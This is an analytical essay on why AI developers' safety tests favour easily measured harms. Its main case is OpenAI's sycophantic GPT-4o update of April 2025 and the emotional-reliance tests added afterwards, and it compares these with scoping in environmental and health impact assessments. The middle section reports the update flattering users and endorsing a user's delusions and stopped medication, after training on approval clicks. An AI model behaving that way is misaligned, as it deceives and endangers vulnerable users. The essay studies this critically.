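| Easy to measure | Offensive content, which half of developers' release reports cover | Environmental cost since 2023; moderators' pay and hours |
| Hard to measure | Help with biological weapons; manipulation, at Google | Loss of skill; concentration of power |

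The table can't show how many harms belong in each cell, because its examples were chosen to fill the cells. To count them, an auditor would need people who hadn't seen the tests to rate how hard each harm is to measure. If nearly all the harms were in the top left and bottom right cells, difficulty of measurement would predict the gaps well, even with a few striking exceptions.

"Neglected" also means different things in the two rows. Developers may well have a figure for environmental impact that they don't publish, but they probably have none for lost skill. A change in disclosure rules could fix the first problem within months, but not the second.

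A simple comparison of cost and value can produce all four cells. Suppose an easy test costs a developer $50,000 and a hard one costs $2 million, roughly what the biology trial cost. The developer might value a test because it helps avoid a scandal, comply with a law, or prevent a harm that its staff take seriously.

| Value of the result to the developer | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Not run | Not run |
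| $500,000 | Run | Not run |
| $5 million | Run | Run |

Difficulty of measurement changes the developer's decision only in the middle row. Moderators' wages seem to belong in the top row, since a developer could report them cheaply and usually doesn't. Biological weapons belong in the bottom row. In the middle row, the developer would run the hard test if it became either cheaper or more valuable, so it makes little sense to ask whether incentives or measurement is the single cause.

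Nobody knows which row lost skill is in, and the remedy depends on it. If it is in the middle row, developers would probably use a cheap and credible test if a funder paid researchers to develop one. If it is in the top row, developers would ignore even a free test that might embarrass them, and only a legal duty or pressure from customers would help.

### Which form of the claim survives

The weak form, that easily measured harms get more tests than their importance warrants, holds up reasonably well. Offensive content accounts for about half of the outside evaluations in Reuel and colleagues' data, and few people would say it causes half of the social harm from AI. An evaluation developer gave ease of measurement as a reason, and OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include measurability. The neglect of moderators' wages, which are easy to measure, doesn't refute the weak form, because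 it doesn't require every neglected harm to be hard to measure.

The strong form, that ease of measurement is the main cause, is less well supported. It doesn't fit the decline in environmental reporting, the difference between Gemma and Gemini, the biology trial or the change at the UK institute. Reputation, severity and politics explain those cases better. Measurement may still be the main cause of the gaps for diffuse harms, since the best data leave those harms out.

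The strong form's other claim, that the skew grows over time, has little support here. Scores for environmental cost, which is comparatively easy to estimate, showed the clearest decline since 2022, and scores for offensive content stayed roughly flat.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a hard-to-measure harm suddenly becomes a scandal. If difficulty holds developers back, they should keep waiting until researchers find a better method. If incentives matter more, new tests should appear within months, using methods that were already available.

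## How sycophancy and emotional reliance came to be tested

In April 2025, OpenAI faced a scandal after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time. By the end of October, it had added emotional reliance, a related harm, to its standard tests.

### The decision to release the update

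The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and reached all users by April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some user reports. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

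OpenAI traces the problem to training. Several reward signals determine which replies become more likely during reinforcement learning, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had put it on the testers' list of things to look for.

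OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model on those clicks. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI overruled the testers, whose impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on prompts written in advance.

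Sycophancy wasn't especially hard to measure. Georgetown Law points to two public datasets for testing it. The datasets mostly check whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's stated views, so they could have missed a model encouraging anger or delusions, but they would have been an easy place to start. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet connected that research to its release process.

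Within two days of releasing the update, OpenAI could see from ordinary use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day. The flattery was crude enough to spot easily, but a slightly flattering model might have stayed in place for months.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. The second promise goes further because it lets OpenAI stop a release over a harm that no one can yet measure properly. As of late July, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

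### The tests added in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the standard safety tests for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The system card for GPT-5.1, published the next month, lists both as part of the model's safety review before release.

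OpenAI began by writing guides to good and bad replies. The guide for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI then estimated how common such signs were:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |
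| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that size, 0.15% is 750,000 people.

OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially, because small errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users are emotionally attached, and a detector finds all 15 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 115 people, about 100 of them wrongly. Without a correction, the estimate would be nearly eight times the true number.

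More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to compare the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. They agreed with each other about whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, which is lower than it sounds. If half the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be between:

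(0.71 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.42 and (0.77 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable replies on the automated test for emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%, so failures fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%. The table gives the same calculation for all three subjects, next to OpenAI's other two estimates.

| Subject | Fall in failures, automated test | Fall in failures, real traffic | Fall in failures, clinicians' ratings |
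|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The three estimates roughly agree for suicide, which OpenAI was already testing. For the two new subjects, the automated tests show more than twice the improvement that the clinicians saw. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version scored low on them. And it used the same guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the model may have learned OpenAI's rules better than what clinicians want. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed, but the clinicians' 42% is probably a more reliable estimate than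 the 94% of how much the replies improved.

### What a passing score means

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a metric called "not_unsafe", which is the share of replies that a grading model classifies as complying with OpenAI's policy.

Suppose someone talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night and has stopped seeing friends. The model still gets full marks on the test if each reply is kind, sensible and within policy. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. The reply is decent, but the question also invites the user to keep chatting, and the test doesn't cover whether the user calls a friend afterwards.

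The choice of conversations further narrows the harm being measured. OpenAI tests replies in difficult conversations that already show signs of emotional reliance, so someone who depends on ChatGPT for every small decision but never says anything affectionate to it would be unlikely to appear in the test.

Testing a model's replies measures the harm of sycophancy much more directly than the harm of emotional reliance. The April update failed because its replies were bad, and a grader checking them for flattery and encouragement of delusions would probably have caught the problem.

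### What OpenAI's cards reported in late 2026

A year later OpenAI was testing more kinds of conversation, but it was still mostly scoring replies. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, and that it trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships.

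Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describe two further kinds of mental health test. One uses simulated users who try to draw out bad replies, which allows longer and more realistic conversations but can't show whether a real user loses touch with friends. The other is MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about ordinary conversations on stress or relationships. The benchmark covers a wider range of subjects, but it too evaluates the model's responses rather than their effects on users.

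Emotional reliance wasn't among the main points of OpenAI's next major card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the seven highlights that open the November card: cybersecurity, AI that improves itself, alignment, jailbreaks, awareness of being tested, evasion of monitoring, and competitors copying the model. The card also has a section on model safety and behaviour, so the list shows what OpenAI chose to emphasise rather than what it tested.

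Outside testers have concentrated on crises too. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation that tested 77 versions of leading models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but some still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

OpenAI has shown that it can test for risks that build up over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that writes short notes about worrying signs and keeps them for a limited period, so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, the rate of safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI limited this work to those acute dangers and says it may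 next try similar methods in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention dependence. The fact that dependence develops over more than one conversation therefore can't be the only obstacle to testing for it.

### Studies of the slower harm

Researchers had already measured emotional dependence in ChatGPT users before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In March, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for nine groups in all. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot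 and problematic use.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were in. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause, but their results were mixed. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been. It also lasted only four weeks, and the harm may take months to develop.

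One result bears directly on OpenAI's choice of test conversations. Personal conversations tended to lower dependence compared with open-ended ones, while non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. If that holds up, a test built from emotional conversations would miss some of the people most at risk.

Anthropic researchers instead studied real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300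 conversations, of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. OpenAI's problem with thumbs-up clicks had thus appeared at another company, with another model. The finding also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

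Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, and mostly could not tell whether anyone was harmed. They classified conversations one at a time, so they could not see whether someone returned every day for a year. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. The trial measured changes in people but included fewer than a thousand participants. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by surveying a large group of consenting users for a year and comparing their answers with their conversations.

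### Investment and narrowing

Emotional reliance may have been hard to measure mainly because nobody had funded the work. OpenAI added its first release test for emotional reliance within six months of the scandal, using written policies, grading models and clinicians' ratings, all of which were already available. This is what the incentive explanation predicts. The April update may not have been the only incentive, since the New York Times had also reported on users whose conversations with ChatGPT fed their delusions.

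On the other reading, OpenAI made the harm testable by replacing it with a smaller one. It replaced dependence that develops over months with signs of attachment in a conversation, then with replies that break a policy, and finally with a grading model's verdict on those replies. Under the simple coverage formula, emotional reliance has counted as covered since October 2025, although OpenAI's test provided no new evidence about whether users were becoming dependent. A score of 97% can also make it look as if little work remains.

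Both readings are partly right. Investment explains why OpenAI got a test so quickly, and narrowing explains why it was this particular test, which can run before every release. That speed is not evidence that dependence itself was easy to measure. The four-week trial measured dependence directly, so it is better evidence that more investment would help, but OpenAI has not made a trial like it a condition of release.

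OpenAI could have tested how much this narrowing matters. In October 2025 it had two versions of the same model, one that passed its emotional reliance test 50% of the time and one that passed 97% of the time. It could have introduced the higher-scoring version gradually, in random order, and surveyed users of both versions over the following months. If users of the higher-scoring version had become less dependent than the others, the test would be a useful stand-in for the harm. If there had been no difference, OpenAI would have learned that the score is a poor measure of dependence. The main objection is ethical, since some users would have kept the lower-scoring version for longer, and it is stronger for users in crisis. OpenAI could have moved those users to the higher-scoring version at once and still run the comparison on everyone else.

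## What scoping leaves out of environmental and health assessments

For about half a century, environmental assessors have been narrowing the harms they study, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance. Governments publish many of the finished assessments, so researchers have read hundreds of them and counted what is missing.

### How scoping arose

The United States introduced environmental impact assessment in 1970 with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it has to write an environmental impact statement setting out the likely effects and the alternatives. Mulvihill writes in *Scoping* that assessors in the first decade often studied "everything under the sun" without reaching a conclusion. They handed enormous reports to officials, who still couldn't tell what a project was likely to do.

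In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, proposed rules that made scoping compulsory. The agency in charge had to invite other agencies and interested members of the public to help choose the issues that needed full analysis. *New Rules for the NEPA Process*, a legal commentary, explains that the remaining issues would get only a cursory discussion. Agencies had always planned what their statements would cover, but the Council complained in its *Scoping Guidance* (1981) that they had too often done so out of public view. The reform was meant to save work on issues that worried nobody and to identify important ones early by asking the people most likely to know about them. Agencies remained responsible for any significant effect that turned up after scoping. The Council has since withdrawn the guidance.

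Mulvihill thinks scoping has mostly narrowed assessments since then. He gives no figures, but he describes practices ranging from open exercises that let the public reframe the questions to closed ones in which regulators set narrow terms before anyone else has a say.

The European Union adopted a weaker version in its 1997 directive. An early plan would have made scoping compulsory, but member states objected, and the final text required them to offer at least a voluntary procedure. The UK chose the voluntary option, which let a developer ask the local planning authority for a "scoping opinion" on what the statement should cover. The authority had five weeks to answer unless both sides agreed to a longer period. In practice, developers and their consultants had a great deal of influence over the scope of their own assessments.

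### Efficiency against precaution

Assessors must judge which effects are likely to be significant before they have studied them properly. Those who prioritize precaution will keep a doubtful effect in scope, because a lack of evidence is a poor reason to ignore a harm that could be serious and permanent. Others will drop it for the sake of efficiency, since each extra topic costs money, delays the decision and makes the report harder to read.

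Snell and Cowell (2006) argue in *Scoping in environmental impact assessment* that scoping can't easily serve both precaution and efficiency, and they asked British practitioners how they reconciled the two. They drew on eight interviews and 19 questionnaires, all from consultants and planning officers. Only about a quarter of recipients returned the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough. Two thirds of respondents said a fundamental reason for scoping was to reduce environmental risk, and about half saw better scoping as a major way to reduce delays. But when they defended their actual choices, they mostly talked about efficiency.

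One consultant described sending a planning authority a table that listed each issue as scoped in or scoped out, with reasons. The authority moved all the ticks from the "out" column to the "in" column and returned the table as its formal opinion. Other respondents attributed this kind of response to fear of legal challenges. A consultant called local authorities "absolutely paranoid" about them, and planning officers admitted the fear themselves. If an objector shows that an assessment skipped something the regulations require, a court can cancel the project's permission. The developer pays for the assessment, so an unnecessary chapter on farmland costs the authority very little.

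Snell and Cowell found that this caution didn't bring unusual risks into scope. Practitioners protected themselves by covering the topics that everyone else covered, and one described a standard list of about ten, including noise, air quality and landscape. Clients resisted paying for work on climate change because they couldn't see a direct link to their own project and didn't see why they should pay to study something that many developments cause together. Respondents recognised the risk of accidents as important but felt that it stretched the meaning of "environmental".

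An assessment can therefore cover too many topics and still omit some that it should cover. Fear of litigation leads assessors to include the topics a judge would expect to find, but does little to make them cover novel, indirect or cumulative effects.

Who takes part in scoping also affects what it leaves out. None of Snell and Cowell's respondents considered public consultation important at this stage. Some said that designs were still changing, and others that the public would be confused or would use the occasion to organise opposition. An earlier survey by Becker and Wood (2003), which Snell and Cowell cite, found that 15% of planning authorities and a third of consultancies consulted the public during scoping. Residents are often the most likely to know about an effect that isn't on the standard list, though they may well be hard to consult about an unfinished design.

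### The complaint that scoping excludes too little

Many critics of environmental assessment think it covers too much. Environmental statements in one recent international sample ran from hundreds to tens of thousands of pages. The Office for Environmental Protection, the watchdog for England and Northern Ireland, notes that the government and others have criticised the process as slow and bureaucratic, with long and inaccessible reports. In a 2016 survey it cites, only 13% of respondents thought assessment had led to extensive changes in project plans, while 42% thought it had mainly led to limited changes. This gives some support to people who doubt that all this work is worthwhile, though it doesn't show that shorter reports would have done better.

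Snell and Cowell compared two scoping reports for essentially the same scheme, a large redevelopment of army land for which two companies were competing. The first company's report had 98 pages of detailed text, plus appendices, and read almost like a full assessment, but it didn't consider subtler effects such as changes to the local microclimate. The second company's shorter report considered microclimate and construction waste, then scoped both out as insignificant. The planning officer found the shorter report easier to use, because the longer one had attracted many comments unrelated to scoping.

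The second report left two effects out of the full assessment, and a researcher who read only the final statement would count both as missing. Most studies of what assessments omit count the absent topics without establishing whether each effect was large enough to be worth assessing, so some of the gaps they find are probably sensible omissions.

### Short time spans and cumulative effects

Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, examined 68 statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They took roughly the ten most recent from each place, most begun between 2012 and 2015. Nine people collected the data after practising together on a trial statement, and they mostly recorded what each statement reported rather than judging the project themselves.

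The clearest omission was of long-term effects. Some mines release acid into nearby water, and can keep doing so for decades or centuries after they close. Of the nine statements in the sample for mines with this risk, eight considered only the short term, and most covered no more than four years after closure. All nine companies planned some treatment, such as adding lime or capping the rock, which may be enough at particular sites. But Singh and colleagues cite reviews showing that such treatments tend to fail without upkeep, and that nobody knows how well they work over the long term. Nine mines is a small sample, and the researchers chose acid drainage because its persistence is so well known, so other long-lasting effects may be assessed better or worse.

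The researchers had also hoped to check whether assessors studied a large enough area by comparing that area with the range of the animals living there. They couldn't, because assessors often named a species without making clear which population they had studied.

Cumulative effects received even less attention. Suppose two industrial plants would each kill 10% of the fish in a river. Together they might kill about 20%, or they might kill 40% if fish weakened by warm water from one plant are more likely to die from the other's pollution. Ecologists find that such interactions are common, but only 4% of the statements explicitly considered that effects might combine in any way other than addition. Another 15% considered only addition. In 53%, the assessors described a method without mentioning how effects combine, and in the remaining 28% they reported results without describing a method.

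Earlier American studies examined the simpler question of whether environmental assessments mentioned cumulative effects. An agency uses these shorter documents to decide whether a project needs a full environmental impact statement. An omission at this stage can be decisive, because the agency doesn't prepare the full statement if it finds no significant effect.

*Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments* (McCold and Holman, 1995) covers a sample of 89 environmental assessments from the first half of 1992, of which only 35 (39%) mentioned cumulative effects. Eight of the 35 concluded that there were none, and another five identified possible effects but called them insignificant. None of these 13 gave evidence for its conclusion. Nineteen dealt with some natural resources but not others. Eighteen listed other projects that might add to the harm, but only similar projects, usually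 ones that the same agency was responsible for. *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) reports that the term appeared in 14 of 30 assessments (47%), and that the discussions seldom had clear boundaries in space or time.

*Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* (Cooper and Canter, 1997) reviewed 33 full statements and found that documentation had improved since 1990 but still had gaps and inconsistencies. Cooper and Sheate (2002), cited in *Same Space, Different Standards* (2022), thought that the cumulative part of an assessment could be its most meaningful part. Yet *Obligations and aspirations* found that this part of the assessments for the world's largest offshore wind farms, all in UK waters, did not meet the needs of the officials who had to manage cumulative effects.

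Assessors can also study an effect and then dismiss it. The typical statement in the sample of 68 reported two significant effects from the project itself and no significant cumulative effects. In about a fifth of the statements, assessors judged significance both before and after accounting for the developer's planned remedies. They initially rated 447 effects with a planned remedy as significant, but decided that only 22 of these would remain significant with the remedy in place. Singh and colleagues found no statement in which assessors examined both how well the remedies would work and how uncertain this was.

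The low numbers may mean that the process works, because developers drop or redesign the worst projects before anyone writes a statement. They may also mean that the methods are biased against finding significant harm. Singh and colleagues can't rule out either explanation, though the untested remedies make the second more plausible.

### Health beyond toxic exposure

A project can affect people's health through jobs, rents, diet, noise and fear as well as through chemicals. *Rethinking human health impact assessment* (Steinemann, 2000) examined 42 American environmental impact statements and found that more than half did not mention health. The rest covered it narrowly, usually by estimating how much a single substance would raise the risk of cancer over one generation. This method misses other illnesses, the combined effect of several substances, and harm that reaches people through poverty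 or bad housing.

Australian assessors covered a wider range of effects, but *Human health and wellbeing in environmental impact assessment in New South Wales* (2009) found that none of the 22 major-project assessments it audited explicitly considered health. The assessments covered traditional exposures, such as those in the physical environment, and to a lesser extent social and economic effects, but none used health data, traced a path from an exposure to an illness, or examined whether some groups would suffer more than others. An assessor could therefore predict how much noise a road would add without considering whether it would disturb people's sleep.

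New South Wales's separate health assessments were not much wider at first. *The Art of the Possible*, an account of practice there, reports that those done as part of an EIA had concentrated on microbial contamination, noise, air and water. Officials were gradually able to add physical activity, open space and links between communities for some projects, including a port expansion and a road tunnel. Bond and Langstaff's *Cultural heritage in EIA* (2004) reports that earlier researchers had found the coverage of socio-economic effects in the UK inadequate.

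American law did not require such a narrow approach. *Integrating Human Health into Environmental Impact Assessment* (Bhatia and Wernham, 2008) points out that the NEPA regulations listed cultural, economic, social and health effects alongside ecological ones. In practice, assessors often treated compliance with pollution limits as proof that a project was safe. This practice overlooked people who are unusually sensitive to pollution and streets where the air is much worse than the city's average.

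Bhatia and Wernham describe an attempt to widen the scope of an assessment in San Francisco, where a developer wanted to demolish 360 rent-controlled flats and build 1,400 condominiums. City planners decided at the scoping stage that this would not harm people or housing, because the number of homes would rise. Tenants replied that the planners had ignored evictions and rents. The city's health department then did a brief HIA, using existing data and focus groups with tenants. The department predicted stress, overcrowding, hunger as rent took up more of people's income, and the loss of help from friends and neighbours.

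The prediction was qualitative, with no estimate of how many people would fall ill, but it persuaded the planners. They told the developer to either assess displacement and its health effects or change the design. Tenants were also campaigning against the project, and the city was considering a temporary ban on demolitions. The developer agreed to keep 360 of the new flats rent-controlled, with lifetime leases for the existing tenants.

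Inupiat communities in northern Alaska had testified for years about the effects of oil development, including asthma from gas flaring, diabetes as shop-bought food replaced hunted food, and high rates of suicide and domestic violence. Federal agencies had mostly left these concerns out of their environmental impact statements. When tribal and local representatives argued that the law already covered health and that public health data were readily available, two agencies agreed. They acknowledged that their staff lacked the expertise and invited Wernham to draft health sections for three statements.

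In Oakland, a university team that included Bhatia assessed a plan for 3,100 waterfront homes and reached quantitative and qualitative conclusions about pedestrian collisions, noise, air pollution and displacement. The city was legally obliged to consider additional facts, but the team's work had little influence on the city's assessment or on the design. Bhatia and Wernham think this was mainly because the team had no official role and no alliance with local residents. The work also came late in the process.

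These three cases were described by people who took part in them, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. They do show that numbers are neither necessary nor sufficient to get a health effect into scope.

### Which causes of ill health get numbers

Some health assessments aim to quantify harm, and these can include only harms that can be measured. *Expert perspectives on exposure-response functions for urban health policy* (2025) explains that before assessors can calculate anything, they need reason to believe that the exposure affects health and an exposure-response function, which gives the change in illness or death for each change in exposure.

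Suppose that deaths rise by 8% for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles in a cubic metre of air. A planned road would add 1 microgram for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 normally die each year. Then:

extra deaths = 1,000 × (1.08^(1/10) − 1) ≈ 8 a year

The road would also separate some people from their friends, and a few of them might become depressed. If nobody has estimated a function relating this separation to depression, the harm counts as zero in the total.

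Transport models show which effects assessments usually include. *What Is the Best Practice Method* (2020) compares models of the benefits of walking and cycling, including those by Zheng et al. (2010), Woodcock et al. (2013) and Zapata-Diomedi et al. (2017). *Rapid Assessment of Environmental Health Impacts for Policy Support* (2015) describes a New Zealand road transport model whose designers reviewed the evidence for each pathway from transport to ill health.

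| Model | Physical activity | Air pollution | Injuries | Noise | Distress or isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, 2010 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Woodcock, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zapata-Diomedi, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The New Zealand study notes that injury data are easy to obtain because the authorities collect them routinely. Four models can't represent the whole field, but these omit much of what *The Health Cost of Transport in Cities* (2021) includes in the total cost, such as distress, well-being and grief, including a family's grief after a fatal crash. *Ancillary health effects of climate mitigation scenarios as drivers of policy uptake* (2017) reviewed studies of how climate policies affect health, many of them through transport. Some of the studies included well-being and mental health, but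 they considered death most often.

Methods do exist for including mental health in these models, though, so assessors can't justify leaving it out by saying that nobody knows how to include it. Woodcock and colleagues included depression among the illnesses that physical activity affects. A Dutch study, *Preventing common mental health problems by increasing neighbourhood socioeconomic status* (2025), calculated how many cases of depression and anxiety Rotterdam could prevent under two hypothetical changes in neighbourhood socioeconomic status. It used publicly available data and the same basic method that researchers use for air pollution. Its result depends on neighbourhood status causing the illness and not merely accompanying it, which is harder to establish than for a pollutant.

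In *Assessing environmental impacts of major transport infrastructure projects*, Harris, Riley and colleagues found a similar ranking in ordinary assessments. They analysed documents and interviewed people involved in four Australian projects, three roads and a light railway. In formal health risk assessments for two of the roads, assessors mostly quantified air pollution, including its effects on illness and death, and described noise and other risks in words. Social effects got less detail. Across all four projects, assessors neglected or omitted mental health, although interviewees described the stress of people whose homes the government was compulsorily buying.

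Most interviewees preferred numbers, which they saw as rigorous and objective when presented to the public or the planning department. The light railway's assessors covered health largely in words, as part of a social assessment, and Harris and colleagues considered that rigorous too.

Quantitative HIAs also seem to be growing faster than other kinds. *Evaluation and optimization of municipal-level health impact assessment policies in China* (2025) cites a review by Lamprecht and colleagues, who found a large increase in HIA publications over 15 years. Most of the increase came from assessments that researchers started themselves, while traditional HIAs, which follow a set of steps alongside a real decision, showed no clear rise. Lamprecht and colleagues also found that people increasingly use the term "HIA" for modelling studies and quantitative risk assessments. *Quantitative Health Impact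 Assessment of Environmental Exposures Linked to Urban Transport* (2025) uses the term this way, and notes that researchers often do such work as a desk exercise, whereas the World Health Organization's definition of HIA stresses effects on vulnerable groups.

This trend in publications looks like a drift towards what is measurable, and it is some of the only evidence about change over time. But academics have to publish and local officials don't, so the traditional kind could be growing without appearing much in journals.

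Low- and middle-income countries also account for little of the published work. Their share was 6% in 2008 and had risen to 11% more recently. An earlier review, *Systematic Literature Review of Health Impact Assessments in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (2019), found 57 studies from 26 of the 156 countries it searched for. Air pollution was among the leading topics.

### Measurability, interest and law

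Researchers who count omissions usually also explain them, but they tend to mix different reasons together. Canter and Kamath (1995), in *Questionnaire checklist for cumulative impacts*, blame the neglect of cumulative effects on both confusion about boundaries and a lack of emphasis. Bhatia and Wernham cite the difficulty of tracing how environmental change affects health, but also agencies' legal mandates, missing guidance and a shortage of staff who know about health. An effect may be left out for at least three reasons: it is hard to measure, the developer prefers a narrow scope, or the law makes it someone else's responsibility.

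Legal requirements affect what assessments cover and who gets consulted. In the four Australian cases, attention to health largely followed official instructions. The planning department required a health assessment for two of the roads and got one for each, and the one with the more detailed requirement was the fullest account of the four. The assessment for the third road, which had no such requirement, covered health the least. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in consultation. Across their sample, 58% of the statements recorded consultation with Indigenous groups (leaving aside England and Wales), compared with 88% for business groups. In British Columbia and New Zealand, where the law strongly requires consultation with Indigenous groups, 100% of the statements recorded it.

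A general duty achieves much less. US agencies have had to consider cumulative effects since 1979, but 13 years later most of the short assessments still didn't mention them. The regulations also named health, yet more than half of the statements Steinemann studied left it out. The specific requirements in Australia may have worked because the assessors knew exactly what the department would look for. Another possible explanation is that public anger about a road led to both the requirement and the careful assessment that followed.

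Developers' self-interest is most visible where health helps their case. The light railway's assessors included health although nobody required it, and presented it as a benefit of the project. In the statements for two of the roads, the developer declared that new public transport and cycle paths were outside the project's responsibility. In all four cases the government was both developer and regulator, which made residents distrust the process. But self-interest can also keep the scope broad, as when some of the British developers in Snell and Cowell's study assessed everything on the standard list because they feared losing their permission in court.

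Developers who want a narrower assessment can also take advantage of vague legal definitions. Mulvihill describes Canadian developers who argue that a mine and the new highway serving it are separate projects, so that neither assessment has to cover their combined effects. The Office for Environmental Protection says the law could be clearer about where one project ends and another begins, and about how to determine indirect effects.

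Measurement difficulty is the hardest of the three to isolate. Cooper and Canter state that cumulative effects got little attention because methods and procedures were limited, not because the effects were unimportant. This is the most direct claim in the literature that measurability is to blame. But they brought this explanation to their review, and counting what 33 statements documented can't test it.

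The two Australian road assessments come closer to a fair comparison. In each, the same developer had to assess health under the same requirement, and its assessors quantified air pollution while giving mental health little or no attention. Measurability is a plausible explanation for this, but a weaker one for the treatment of noise, because the New Zealand model had already included noise as one of its four pathways. Interviewees also said health risk assessments were necessary because communities feared the risks, so public concern may have influenced the choice too.

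Other evidence counts against measurability as the main cause. Becker and Wood's survey, as Snell and Cowell report it, found that British practitioners rated landscape and visual intrusion among their highest concerns, alongside traffic, noise and air quality, even though whether a building spoils a view is largely a matter of opinion. Every one of the 68 statements that Singh and colleagues studied relied on professional judgement for most or all of its conclusions about significance, so assessors plainly don't need a number to include an effect. And the companies in the sample looked only a few years past a mine's closure. Scientists had measured acid drainage at old mines long before then, although predicting it for a new mine is harder.

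The law didn't require precision. Under the American rules, as Bhatia and Wernham describe them, an agency that couldn't obtain important information at a reasonable cost could rely on accepted theory if it avoided pure conjecture. Courts repeatedly accepted expert opinion as a basis for conclusions.

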